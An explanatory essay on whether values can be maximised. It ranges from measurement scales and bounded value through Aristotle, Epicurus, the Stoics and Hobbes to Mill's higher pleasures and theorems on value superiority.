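# Whether human values can be maximised: differences of kind, quantities of value, and limits to value

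## What it means to maximise a value

To maximise something is to bring about as much of it as possible. Many theories of ethics and rational choice make this a central aim. The talk *Why I am not a consequentialist*, a critic's introduction, defines consequentialism as the theory that "the fundamental aim of morality is to maximize value". Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and economists describe consumers as maximising utility. The thing to be maximised, such as happiness or utility, is called the *maximand*. Critics reply that some of the things people care about most do not come in amounts, or that having more of them is not what matters.

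It is clear what it means to maximise the money in an account. A balance of £2,000 is twice a balance of £1,000, the balances of two accounts can be added, and an owner who cares only about the balance can always tell which of two options serves that aim better. It is less clear what it means to maximise friendship. The word "more" has some use here, since people speak of closer friendships and of having more friends, but it is unclear what would make one friendship twice another, or whether two lukewarm friendships equal one close one. And a person who drops an old friend to gain two new ones seems to have misunderstood something, even though they now have more friends. These difficulties are separate, so an argument that establishes one does not establish the others.

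### Rankings and best options

Maximising a value requires at least a ranking. Luce and Suppes set two conditions for a ranking in *Representational Measurement Theory*, a survey of how numbers represent things. It must be transitive, which means that if *a* has at least as much of the attribute as *b*, and *b* has at least as much as *c*, then *a* has at least as much as *c*. It must also be connected, which means that of any two objects, one has at least as much as the other, with ties allowed.

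Maximising also requires a best option, one at least as good as every alternative. A finite list of fully ranked options always has one, but an infinite list may not. Suppose someone can name any whole number and receive that many pounds. The options are fully ranked, but each is worse than the next number up, so none is best.

A different problem arises when the ranking of options is incomplete. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which no other option betters. When two options are incomparable (neither is better and they are not equally good), both can be maximal although neither is optimal. Sen thinks it reasonable to take either. He cites Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, although either was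 better than starving. So an agent with an incomplete ranking can still do something like maximising by rejecting every option that is worse than an available alternative and choosing from the rest.

### Three kinds of scale

A ranking can show which option has more value and which has the most, but not how much more one has than another or how much value there is in total. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information. He was responding to a British committee that had failed to agree, after seven years, on whether sensation can be measured. Three of his types of scale matter for value.

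An *ordinal* scale records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, which the Mohs scale numbers from 1 to 10 according to which mineral scratches which. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Diamond gets 10, topaz 8 and gypsum 2, but the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2023) points out in *The Sum of Well-Being* that this does not mean the hardness of topaz and the hardness of gypsum add up to that of diamond.

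An *interval* scale records order and the ratios of differences. The standard example is Celsius temperature. The rise from 10° to 30° is twice the rise from 10° to 20°, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). But the zero is a convention, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes. In Fahrenheit the same two readings are 140 and 86, which are not in a ratio of two to one.

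A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, which makes ratios of the amounts themselves meaningful. Length, for example, is measured on a ratio scale. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether they are measured in metres, feet or inches, because changing the unit multiplies every number by the same constant.

A total is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a non-arbitrary zero. Two systems at 2 °C do not have a combined temperature of 4 °C. Nebel observes that the 4 is the sum of their differences from the freezing point of water, not a sum of temperatures. The same holds for well-being, meaning how good things are for a person. If the best scale we can construct for it is an interval scale that allows comparisons between people, we can add up gains and losses within a fixed group to compare policies. But we cannot say whether adding a person would raise the total,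 because that depends on whether her life falls above or below zero, and the zero on an interval scale is arbitrary.

Even a ratio scale does not guarantee a meaningful total. Stevens counts density among the ratio scales, yet two equal blocks of lead are no denser together than apart. A total makes sense only if things can be joined so that their amounts add, as the lengths of rods add when they are laid end to end. Measurement theorists call such an operation *concatenation*. Whether anything comparable exists for human lives is disputed.

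Measurement theory also uses the word "qualitative" differently from ethics, which can cause confusion. In ethics, a qualitative difference between two goods is usually a difference in kind, beyond a difference in how much of something each contains, as when someone says that friendship differs qualitatively from money. In measurement theory, qualitative relations are the relations between things before anyone assigns numbers, such as one rod reaching past another or one mineral scratching another. Luce and Suppes apply the word to any attribute of which we can ask which object has more. Their first example is a plainly quantitative attribute, mass, which we can compare by watching which pan of a balance drops.

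Well-being may be qualitative in the technical sense and still be a quantity. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) builds a theory that takes degrees of well-being as basic and uses numbers only to represent them. On this view, how good something is for a person is not itself a number, just as her height is not. This lets the theory distinguish between everyone's life becoming twice as good and someone halving the unit of measurement, although every number doubles in both cases. Nebel leaves open whether the degrees have any structure that numbers could represent.

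There is some historical reason to doubt that the line between quality and quantity is fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle held that quantities such as lines can be equal or unequal but have no degrees, while qualities such as justice, health and paleness have degrees but no equality. In the fourteenth century Nicole Oresme began drawing the intensities of qualities as geometrical figures, including velocity, which later entered the equations of physics. The scratch test only ranks materials by hardness, but the encyclopedia's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention other tests, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, that measure hardness on a ratio scale. So the fact that we can only rank a good today is weak evidence that it has no amounts.

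### What utilitarians and preference theorists maximise

Classical utilitarianism aims to maximise total happiness. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, defines it as the view that objectively right conduct is whatever produces the most happiness on the whole, counting everyone whose happiness it affects. He takes "greatest happiness" to mean the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, where a pain cancels an equal amount of pleasure. Animals and future people count too. Where the size of the population can vary, the total to maximise is the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, so twenty people at an average of 4 are better than ten at an average of 6. Sidgwick recognised that this requires every feeling to have a quantity (positive, negative or zero) that we can compare at least roughly with every other, since trying to maximise a sum of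 incommensurable elements would be "a mathematical absurdity". In the terms above, he needs a ratio scale and a way of adding happiness across people.

On preference-based accounts, a person's own preferences settle what is good for her, or what it is rational for her to choose. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, quotes the economist John Harsanyi's version, on which "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, argues against measuring a life by happiness because people want real love and real success, and would not settle for an illusion that felt the same. Since people make mistakes, he counts informed preferences, those a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. For example, a pneumonia patient who asks for a useless drug because she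 believes it is the best one has an informed preference for the drug that works. On this account, maximising value means satisfying informed preferences as far as possible, and a *utility function* represents these preferences by giving higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome separates two meanings of "utility" that economists confuse. Sometimes the word means a person's good. In the technical sense, it means the value of a function that represents her preferences, so one thing has more utility than another if and only if she prefers it, and she maximises utility by definition. A hermit and a miser both maximise utility in this sense. This requires only that their preferences be orderly, not that they be trying to accumulate anything. The numbers need only be ordinal when choices involve no risk. For choices between gambles, certain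 axioms yield an interval scale, but Broome denies that this scale has to measure how well a person's life is going.

### Diminishing value and bounded value

Many goods have *diminishing marginal value*, meaning that each further unit adds less value than the one before. The tenth pair of shoes, for example, adds less to a person's life than the first. A good has *bounded value* when its value can never exceed some fixed level, however much of the good there is. Diminishing marginal value does not imply bounded value, as two simple functions show, though people often infer one from the other.

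Let *x* be the amount of some good. One possible measure of its value is log₁₀(1 + *x*), where adding 1 makes the value zero when *x* is zero. Another is 1 − 1/(1 + *x*).

| Amount of the good (*x*) | log(1 + *x*) | 1 − 1/(1 + *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 3 | 0.999 |
| 999,999 | 6 | 0.999999 |

Both functions show diminishing value, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before. Going from 9 units to 10 adds about 0.041 to the logarithm and about 0.009 to the other function. The logarithm has no upper limit and eventually passes any level, though passing 100 takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ units. The other function gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it.

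More is always better on both functions, so they lead to the same choice when there is no risk and only the amount of this good is at stake. They can lead to different choices when something else is also at stake. If a second good is worth 2 on the same scale, any amount of the first good above 99 units outweighs it on the logarithm, but no amount does on the bounded function.

A ceiling on value also does not guarantee a best amount. If the supply of the good is unlimited, someone who values an amount *x* of it at 1 − 1/(1 + *x*) is in the same position as the person invited to name any number of pounds, because every amount is worse than a larger one. If the supply is limited, the best amount on either function is all of it.

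Claims about diminishing or bounded value require more than a ranking. The two functions in the table rank amounts in the same order, so on an ordinal scale they represent the same facts, and there is no answer to whether the value has a ceiling. Someone who says that the value of a long life levels off is therefore committed to something like an interval scale.

### Four different denials

A person who says that nobody can maximise human values may mean any of four things:

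1. No ranking covers all of them.
2. They have a ranking but no sum.
3. They have a sum, but it has a ceiling.
4. The right response to them is something other than producing more.

Goods that can be summed on a single scale can also be ranked, so the first three claims conflict when they are about the same goods. The claim about the right response is compatible with any of them. Each claim can be true where the others are false.

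A person may be unable to rank two goods and still want as much as possible of one of them. Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, in which nobody would die, or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Sen thinks Ashraf may reason as far as he can and still find neither choice at least as good as the other. Yet lives saved can be counted and added, Ashraf need not accept any limit on their value, and he may want to save as many as possible. He lacks only a comparison between the two goods. Sen says the lack of a common unit does not cause the difficulty, since someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them.

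We may be able to rank things by beauty without being able to add their beauty together. Michelangelo's *David* is more beautiful than Fusilli Jerry, a pasta figurine in the sitcom *Seinfeld*, but Nebel doubts that their beauty has a sum. A museum with room for one more statue can still maximise beauty in the full sense by buying the most beautiful one on offer. If beauty has no sum, though, it would make no sense to tell the museum to maximise the total beauty in the building.

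Someone can believe in amounts of value and still reject simple addition. G. E. Moore held that all good things share a single property of goodness in varying degrees. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* explains, he also held that how much a thing contributes depends on what it is combined with. For Tarsney and Thomas, a central dividing line in the theory of value is whether a world's value is just the sum of what its members contribute. Someone who denies that it is must give up Sidgwick's total, but can still rank whole worlds and prefer the best.

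A quantity can be additive and still have an upper limit. For example, the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, but no probability exceeds 1. A candidate can still try to maximise her chance of winning. The limit is possible because, as Luce and Suppes note, probabilities add only when events are mutually exclusive, and one runs out of such events. With length, one can always imagine adding another rod to the end of the row.

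In ethics, a ceiling more often arises because the value of a good levels off even as the amount of it keeps growing. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal of "saturationism", on which welfare stops adding value once enough similar lives exist. Strictly speaking, the value of those lives is then not additive, although their number is.

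The claim about the right response to value doesn't depend on doubts about measurement. Suppose all kept promises are equally valuable, their values add up, and there is no limit to the total. If a woman could get two strangers to keep their promises by breaking one of her own, she may still think she ought to keep hers. Philosophers say that she *honours* promise-keeping by acting as it requires in her own conduct, whereas someone who broke the promise so that the strangers would keep theirs would be *promoting* it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, saying that value lies in goods such as friendship or knowledge leaves open how we should treat those goods.

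A utilitarian can accommodate much of this. Sidgwick insists that the standard of right conduct need not be what people consciously aim at. If the world contains more happiness when people keep their promises without calculating, then utilitarianism recommends that they do so. This explains why a good utilitarian might have the woman's habits, but it doesn't support her belief that she should keep her promise even in the rare case where breaking it would produce more of what matters. A better way of measuring value would not settle that disagreement, since both sides can agree on how much value each choice would produce.

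## Aristotle's household and the trader: wealth and pleasure with and without a limit

Aristotle argues in *Politics* (about 350 BC) that a person who sets out to have as much money as possible has mistaken a tool for a goal, even though money seems suited to maximising because balances add and any balance could be larger. He compares two ways of getting wealth. The head of a household acquires food, clothing, tools and some coin because the family needs them to live well, and so has a reason to stop once the family has enough. The trader buys and sells to end up with more coin than before, so no amount gives him a reason to stop.

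### Wealth as a stock of tools

Aristotle defines riches as a collection of tools for running a household or a state. No craft needs tools of unlimited number or size. A cobbler has no use for a hundredth knife, or for a knife as long as a boat. So Aristotle rejects a line by the Athenian statesman and poet Solon, "No bound to riches has been fixed for man", and sets the bound at the amount of property that a good life needs.

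Beyond that amount, more property is useless or harmful. Thakkar (2023), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, quotes Aristotle's principle that a useful thing serves some purpose, so that too much of it "must either harm or bring no benefit". Thakkar infers that possessions which contribute nothing to a life of virtuous activity are not goods. DesRoches (2014), in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit*, interprets Aristotle as also setting a minimum, since a person needs enough wealth to escape a life of toil but cannot be fully happy above a certain maximum. Human nature sets both limits, so nobody can raise the maximum by wanting more.

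Some scholars doubt that Aristotle believed in a natural limit to wealth, because he also says that wealth from trade has no limit. DesRoches replies that they confuse an endless activity with an unlimited need. People can keep accumulating money indefinitely even though a household can use only so many things.

Aristotle explains the trader's endless activity with a short history of money. Everything we own has two uses. A shoe, for example, can be worn or exchanged. At first people bartered, and only until they had what they needed. When communities began to import and export, they adopted metals that were easy to carry as money, first measuring them by weight and later stamping them to save weighing. Once coin existed, people learned which exchanges brought the most profit, and some came to think that wealth was a quantity of coin. Aristotle's counterexample is Midas, who turned everything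 set before him into gold and so could have starved.

Aristotle accepts that an end can be pursued without limit. Doctors seek health without limit, he says, and every craft aims at achieving its end "to the uttermost". Only the means are limited, because the end sets their limit. The trader's mistake is to treat coin as an end, and so to pursue it without limit, as a doctor pursues health.

Aristotle gives three reasons why people make this mistake. Householders and traders use the same coins, so people easily confuse the two uses and conclude that a household exists to increase its money. Some people are "intent upon living only, and not upon living well". Their desires have no limit, so they want unlimited means of satisfying them. Others do aim at a good life but identify it with bodily pleasure, which seems to depend on property. When trade does not bring them enough, they use every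 other quality and skill to get more, including courage, generalship and medicine.

Aristotle does not blame people just for making money. He tells with some relish how the philosopher Thales, mocked for his poverty, foresaw a large olive harvest, hired all the local presses cheaply in winter and then rented them out at his own price. Thales did it to show that philosophers could be rich if they cared to be. Aristotle's claim that other people's desires are unlimited is an empirical one, and he gives little evidence for it. Psychologists have since asked people directly how much they want.

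### A life that lacks nothing

If the end limits the means, it matters whether the end itself has a limit. In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle argues that there must at least be a last end. People make bridles for the sake of riding, and cavalry ride for the sake of victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would never finish and our desire would be "empty and vain". The last end is happiness, by which he means living and acting well over a whole life, and we never choose it for the sake of anything else.

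Aristotle adds that happiness is self-sufficient, meaning that by itself it makes a life desirable and "lacking in nothing". He argues that if happiness were one good among others, happiness plus some trivial good would be more desirable than happiness alone, because a larger quantity of goods is always more desirable. Since he holds that happiness is the most desirable thing there is, he concludes that it cannot be one good among others.

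Scholars disagree about what this means. Gasser-Wingate, in *Aristotle on Self-Sufficiency, External Goods, and Contemplation*, sets out two readings. On the inclusive reading, happiness is a combination of many goods. On the other, which Gasser-Wingate prefers, happiness is virtuous activity alone, and a life that has it lacks nothing significant because nothing is more worth choosing. Neither reading requires a happy person to have every good, or as much as possible of any. Aristotle does think a happy person needs friends, money, health and decent children, and that greater deeds need more resources, so self-sufficiency does not mean living on little.

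This view still leaves room for more and less. Later in the *Politics*, Aristotle criticises people who are content with a little virtue but "set no limit to their desires of wealth". He argues that wealth, like any tool, has a limit, whereas goods of the soul are more useful the greater they are. He also thinks happiness takes time and requires "a complete life", since one day does not make a person happy any more than one swallow makes a summer.

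### Epicurus and the Stoics on more time

Epicurus, who founded his school in Athens a generation after Aristotle, held that pleasure is the good but that it has a maximum. He says in *Principal Doctrines* that pleasure reaches its limit when everything that causes pain is gone (Doctrine 3), and that bodily pleasure can then only vary (Doctrine 18). On this view, if bread is enough to remove a person's hunger, a banquet would have given her a different pleasure but not a greater one.

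A person can reach this ceiling, unlike a ceiling that value approaches but never reaches. Someone who has eaten her bread has no reason to seek a greater pleasure.

A limit on how pleasant a moment can be does not limit the total over a life, though. If every painless day contains the same amount of pleasure, 20,000 such days contain twice as much as 10,000. Epicurus denies that pleasure adds up this way. In Doctrine 19 he writes that "time that is unlimited and time that is limited afford equal pleasure", provided we measure pleasure by reason. Doctrine 20 explains that the flesh believes it needs unlimited time, but a mind that understands the flesh's limits loses its fear of the future, and so "secures a complete life".

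The explanation doesn't show that more time would add nothing. A person without fear may not need more time, but people can benefit from things they do not need. And if another painless year adds no pleasure, it is hard to see what reason a follower of Epicurus has to prefer living through it to dying painlessly tonight. Epicurus says that the wise mind does not avoid pleasure, but not avoiding pleasure is weaker than having a reason to want more of it.

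The Cyrenaics, an ancient school of hedonists, avoided the problem by giving up the whole life as a goal. Phillip Mitsis notes in *Epicurus' Ethical Theory* that they valued happiness only for the particular episodes of pleasure in it. On their view, there is no complete life that could make a further episode superfluous.

The Stoics went further than Epicurus. In *De Finibus* (Loeb translation, 1931), by the Roman statesman Cicero, a speaker named Cato argues for the Stoics that only virtue is good. Health and wealth have some value, and a wise person has reason to prefer them to illness and poverty, but they make nobody happier. Cato says that honey is sweet because of its own flavour and not by comparison with other foods. In the same way, the value of the good "depends on kind and not on quantity".

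Cato then argues that happiness is no more desirable when it lasts than when it is brief. If the merit of a shoe is to fit the foot, many shoes are no better than few, and big shoes are no better than small ones. Likewise, the merit of right conduct is to suit the occasion, and prolonging it does not make it more suitable. Someone may object that health is worth more when it lasts, so wisdom should be too. Cato answers that duration is the wrong measure for some things, such as an easy childbirth, which nobody thinks would be better if it took longer.

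The Stoic position is coherent, since virtue might be like density, which does not add up when things are joined. But the shoe example does not show that virtue is like this. A shoe that fits for ten years fits no better than one that fits for a day, yet anyone who has to walk for ten years has good reason to want the one that lasts. The Stoics' conclusion follows only if they already assume that nothing except fit matters.

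Cicero makes a related objection in the fourth book. The Stoics hold that a wise man could not be happier, but they admit that he may still lack something and that he works to avoid pain and disease. They call a life with health "more to be accepted" than one without it, but refuse to call it more desirable. A modern economist could represent the wise man's choices with a utility function that gives a higher number to virtue with health than to virtue alone. The Stoics could agree, and reply that the numbers represent what he selects, not how happy he is.

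### Hobbes on desire without a last object

In *Of the Difference of Manners*, the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes disagrees with these philosophers and denies that there is any "utmost aim" or "greatest good" in which a satisfied mind could rest. He calls happiness "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another", in which getting one thing is only a step towards the next. He thinks a man whose desires had ended could no more live than a man whose senses had stopped. Aristotle thought desire would be empty if every aim served a further aim without end, but Hobbes thinks human life consists of such a series.

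Hobbes also explains endless acquisition differently. He attributes to everyone a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that lasts until they die, and he puts this down mainly to insecurity rather than greed or confusion. A man might be content with moderate power, but he cannot be sure of keeping what he has without getting more. Suppose two neighbours would each be satisfied with five units of power, but each is safe only with one unit more than the other. Neither can safely stop acquiring power, although neither wants a sixth unit for its own sake.

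Epicurus says that people who seek fame in order to be safe from others have failed to get what they wanted if their lives are still not secure (Doctrine 7). He recommends withdrawing from the crowd instead. This is good advice where neighbours leave quiet people alone, but Hobbes doubted that they would.

However, Hobbes gives a maximiser little support. Desire can move from one object to the next for ever without anything accumulating. A woman who wants dinner every evening for fifty years is not trying to increase her total number of dinners. If there is no greatest good, there is no single thing she should have as much of as possible.

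### What a maximiser can accept

A modern maximiser can accept Aristotle's limit on wealth without giving up anything. Suppose *w* units of wealth bring a household a benefit of 10*w* − *w*².

| Wealth (*w*) | Benefit | Change from the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +9 |
| 2 | 16 | +7 |
| 3 | 21 | +5 |
| 4 | 24 | +3 |
| 5 | 25 | +1 |
| 6 | 24 | −1 |
| 7 | 21 | −3 |

The slope of the benefit is 10 − 2*w*, which is positive below 5, zero at 5 and negative above it. A householder who wants as much benefit as possible therefore stops acquiring at 5, while a trader who wants as much *w* as possible never stops. In this case excess does harm, and a household with 10 units is no better off than one with none. If excess does neither good nor harm, the benefit stays at 25 after the fifth unit, and any trouble in getting a sixth is a reason not to get it.

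An ordinal scale is enough for this argument, because any other numbers that rank the amounts in the same order also put the peak at 5.

When goods compete, a maximiser may stop even earlier. Suppose *s* hours of study bring a benefit of 12*s* − *s*², which peaks at 6. Suppose also that this benefit adds to the benefit of wealth, and that each unit of wealth takes an hour to acquire. With only seven hours, nobody can reach both peaks. The best division is three hours on wealth and four on study, for a total benefit of 21 + 32 = 53. Moving an hour in either direction lowers the total to 51. So a person who wants only a finite amount of each good may still be maximising overall.

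By the same reasoning, a household that faces insecurity should acquire more. If it needs five units and expects thieves to take three, it should acquire eight. The stopping point disappears only when each person's safety depends on outdoing the others, as with Hobbes's competitors.

Aristotle would probably not see this as an objection. He himself says that the end limits the means and that a craft pursues its end as far as it can. He and the maximiser both think the trader is maximising the wrong thing.

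Aristotle and Sidgwick disagree about whether a happy life is complete. On Sidgwick's view, adding one pleasant afternoon's walk to a life that is happy by Aristotle's standard makes that life better, because it increases the total of happiness. Aristotle holds that adding a small good does not make happiness more desirable.

A maximiser might try to agree with Aristotle by adopting the inclusive reading, on which happiness already contains every good worth having, so nothing can be added and "happiness" is just a name for the best total. But Aristotle does not expect a happy person to have had every possible pleasure, so there will be walks that she has not taken. Alternatively, the maximiser could use a value function that reaches its maximum when a life is complete and stays flat afterwards. Nothing is formally wrong with such a function, and anyone who lives a complete life has maximised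 it. But the example of wealth gives no reason to think that value stops increasing at that point. Extra wealth stops helping because it has no further use or gets in the way of other things, whereas another walk may be worth taking for itself and get in the way of nothing.

Aristotle's remark about the swallow makes his position harder to defend. If length helps to make a life complete, he must explain why another good year adds nothing to a life that is already complete. He could compare a life to a house, which needs a certain number of walls and is then finished. The maximiser will answer that the owner of a finished house may still be better off with another room.

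## Haydn and the oyster: goods that no amount of a lesser good outweighs

If every pleasant walk makes a life better, and the last walk adds as much as the first, then enough walks will make up for the loss of almost anything else. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, measured pleasure in a way that has this consequence. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by arguing in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know some higher pleasures would not trade them for any quantity of a lower one.

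### Bentham's measure and Mill's reply

Bentham held that only pleasures make a person's life go better and only pains make it go worse. In his view, the worth of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. He also listed other dimensions, including how certain a pleasure is, how soon it will come and whether it will lead to more pleasure. In a guide to Mill's book, the philosopher Roger Crisp (1997) points out that these may matter to someone deciding what to do, but do not change what the pleasure is worth when she has it.

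Crisp illustrates the measure with whisky. Suppose a minute of drinking an ordinary blend is worth 1 unit, and a minute of drinking a fine single malt, which is twice as intense a pleasure, is worth 2. Three minutes of the blend are then worth 3 units, and three minutes of the malt are worth 6. But if a guest who picks the malt will look greedy and feel embarrassed for four minutes, at −1 unit a minute, the malt brings only 6 − 4 = 2 units, so the guest does better with the blend.

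On this scale, any pleasure can outweigh any other if it lasts long enough. The essayist Thomas Carlyle dismissed utilitarianism as a "pig philosophy". A follower of Bentham can answer that people, unlike pigs, enjoy poetry, and that poetry usually produces more pleasure overall than a children's game such as push-pin. Mill accepted this answer but wanted a stronger one.

Mill's stronger answer was that the value of a pleasure depends partly on its quality, and that we can discover this by asking people who have experienced it. If almost everyone who knows two pleasures prefers one of them, regardless of any feeling of moral duty, that one is more valuable. If they would not give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of", it is superior in quality. When the judges disagree, Mill goes with the majority.

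Crisp treats the judges' preference as evidence that one pleasure is better, not as what makes it better. He adds that a competent judge must have enjoyed both pleasures in the right way, so a man who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds him of a beautiful lecturer is not a competent judge of philosophy's value.

Mill ranks the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings above those of bodily sensation. Crisp doubts that pleasures fall into two fixed classes, because the same pleasure can be higher than one and lower than another. He would prefer the taste of the cappuccino at a favourite café to any amount of scratching an itch, but would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino.

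### The composer and the oyster

Crisp tests Bentham's measure with a story. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success, travel and good company, and die at seventy-seven. The alternative is the life of an oyster, which contains only mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

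On Bentham's measure, you should accept if the oyster lives long enough. Suppose an average year of Haydn's life contains a thousand times as much pleasure as a year of the oyster's. The two lives are then equally good if the oyster lives for 77,000 years, and the oyster's is better if it lives longer. Many people believe Haydn's life is better however long the oyster lives.

The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had made a similar comparison decades earlier. According to Kraut (2017), *Oysters and Experience Machines*, he compared a million years of a rich human life with an "oyster-like" life of very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and that with enough additional time it would be a million times better.

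Kraut considers, but does not adopt, one way to resist, which is to deny that the oyster's good accumulates. An oyster may want to eat now, but it has no idea of itself as a creature that will exist tomorrow. So perhaps it has one good today and another tomorrow without ever having more good over time. This would also imply that any animal with so simple a mind gains nothing from a second contented year. And it does not help with the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a person choosing between a century of ecstasy and an eternity whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. That person knows he will exist tomorrow, and Parfit still thinks the century would give him the better life.

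### Strong and weak superiority

Ordinarily, enough of a lesser good makes up for a greater one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, describe someone who would rather spend a week in Stockholm than a week in Copenhagen. If the Copenhagen trip were long enough, she would probably prefer it. Measurement theorists call such goods Archimedean.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish two ways goods can fail to behave like this. Suppose more of either good is always better than less.

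- Good A is *strongly superior* to good B if any amount of A, however small, is better than any amount of B, however large.
- Good A is *weakly superior* to good B if some amount of A is better than any amount of B, however large.

Suppose two goods, A and B, come in units. A is strongly superior to B if a single unit of A is better than any number of units of B. A is weakly superior to B if there is some number of units of A that is better than any number of units of B. Strong superiority implies weak superiority, but not the reverse.

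The philosopher W. D. Ross endorsed strong superiority when he suggested that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. James Griffin thought weak superiority more plausible. He suggested that fifty years at a very high level of well-being, with close relationships, real accomplishment and an appreciation of beauty, are better than any number of years barely worth living. This leaves open whether a single year or afternoon at that high level would also be better.

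### Superiority without infinite value

Haydn's life can be worth more than any amount of oyster pleasure without being infinitely valuable. Suppose *n* years as an oyster are worth 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ). The first year is worth 1, and each later year adds nine tenths of what the year before it added. The total is always less than 10, so if Haydn's life is worth 10, it is worth more than any number of years as an oyster.

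| Years as an oyster (*n*) | Total value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 5.70 |
| 9 | 6.13 |
| 18 | 8.50 |
| 100 | 9.9997 |

The total value of the oyster-years always rises but never reaches 10. If Haydn's whole life is worth 12, the highest value in the example, it is better than any number of oyster-years. Half of his life, worth 6, is better than eight oyster-years but worse than nine. So if we count in half-lives, Haydn's kind of life is weakly but not strongly superior to the oyster's, because it takes two half-lives to be better than any number of oyster-years.

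A preference that seems to reflect a difference in kind can therefore come from a limit on value. Crisp anticipates this explanation and objects that the oyster enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first. But a person can accept that and still think the value of the oyster's life levels off. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish how much pleasure a life contains from how much that pleasure contributes to the life's value. Total pleasure can grow steadily while each addition contributes less.

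Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use this distinction to answer Jonathan Riley, a Mill scholar. Riley argues that hedonists who recognise only intensity and duration have to add values up, because each unit of pleasure contributes as much as every other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that if a life contains ten equal units, we can credit each with a tenth of the life's value, but it does not follow that an eleventh unit would add as much as the tenth did.

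This explanation makes later years worth almost nothing. On the formula above, all the years after the hundredth, however many there are, add less than 0.0003 in total. The oyster gets that much value from less than two and a half hours of its first year. If the oyster feels exactly the same in its second century as in its first, it is hard to see why the second should matter so little. A formula that levelled off more slowly would have the same problem later in the oyster's life.

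### From Haydn's life to the oyster's in small steps

Opponents of superiority often use a *spectrum argument*. It starts by comparing Haydn's life with one whose pleasures are slightly less intense or refined. The second life seems better overall if it is long enough. A third life, with slightly worse pleasures again, seems better than the second if it is longer still. After enough steps, the series reaches an oyster's life of enormous length. If each life is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the oyster's life is better than Haydn's.

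A defender of superiority has to reject one of the steps. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove in *Millian Superiorities* that if the first good in a finite series is weakly superior to the last, then some good in the series is weakly superior to the one immediately after it. The proof assumes that the ranking of goods is transitive and complete.

The proof can start with three goods: Haydn's music, cheerful songs and oyster pleasure. Suppose some amount of Haydn, say a thousand hours, is better than any amount of oyster pleasure. If a thousand hours of Haydn are also better than any amount of cheerful songs, Haydn is weakly superior to the songs. If they are not, some amount of songs is at least as good as a thousand hours of Haydn, and so is better than any amount of oyster pleasure, which makes the songs weakly superior to oyster pleasure. With more goods in the series, we can repeat the reasoning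 until we find one that is weakly superior to the next.

The break between the neighbours need not be strong superiority. In an artificial example from the same paper, three goods, here called a symphony, a song and a jingle, are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each extra copy of a good adds half as much value as the copy before.

| Good | One | Two | Three | Never reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symphony | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
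| Song | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Jingle | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One symphony is better than any number of jingles, because the jingles' total value never reaches 4. So the symphony is strongly superior to the jingle. But three songs are better than one symphony, and three jingles are better than one song, so neither the symphony nor the song is strongly superior to the next good down. Each is only weakly superior to it, because two symphonies are better than any number of songs, and two songs are better than any number of jingles.

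Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree about what to conclude from their theorem. According to Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Rabinowicz accepts that one good can be weakly superior to another that is only marginally worse. Arrhenius finds this incredible, and concludes that no good is superior to another if we can construct a series of marginal steps between them.

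Jensen supports Rabinowicz's reading by pointing out that weak superiority depends only on how value accumulates as we add copies of a good. Even the worse good can be weakly superior. Suppose one oyster-year is worth 1 and one jingle is worth 2. If the total value of oyster-years follows the formula that rises towards 10, while that of jingles never reaches 4, then enough oyster-years are better than any number of jingles. Weak superiority therefore doesn't show that single items differ greatly in value. But this also makes it less like what Mill had in mind, since he thought the pleasures of the intellect were far better than those of the body.

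Whether a break is credible may depend on the goods. We have little reason to expect one between two pleasures that differ only slightly in intensity. Griffin thought a break would naturally come at the point where people can no longer appreciate beauty and have only "kicks of kitsch". On his view, a small change in a person's abilities can remove one good and leave her with another.

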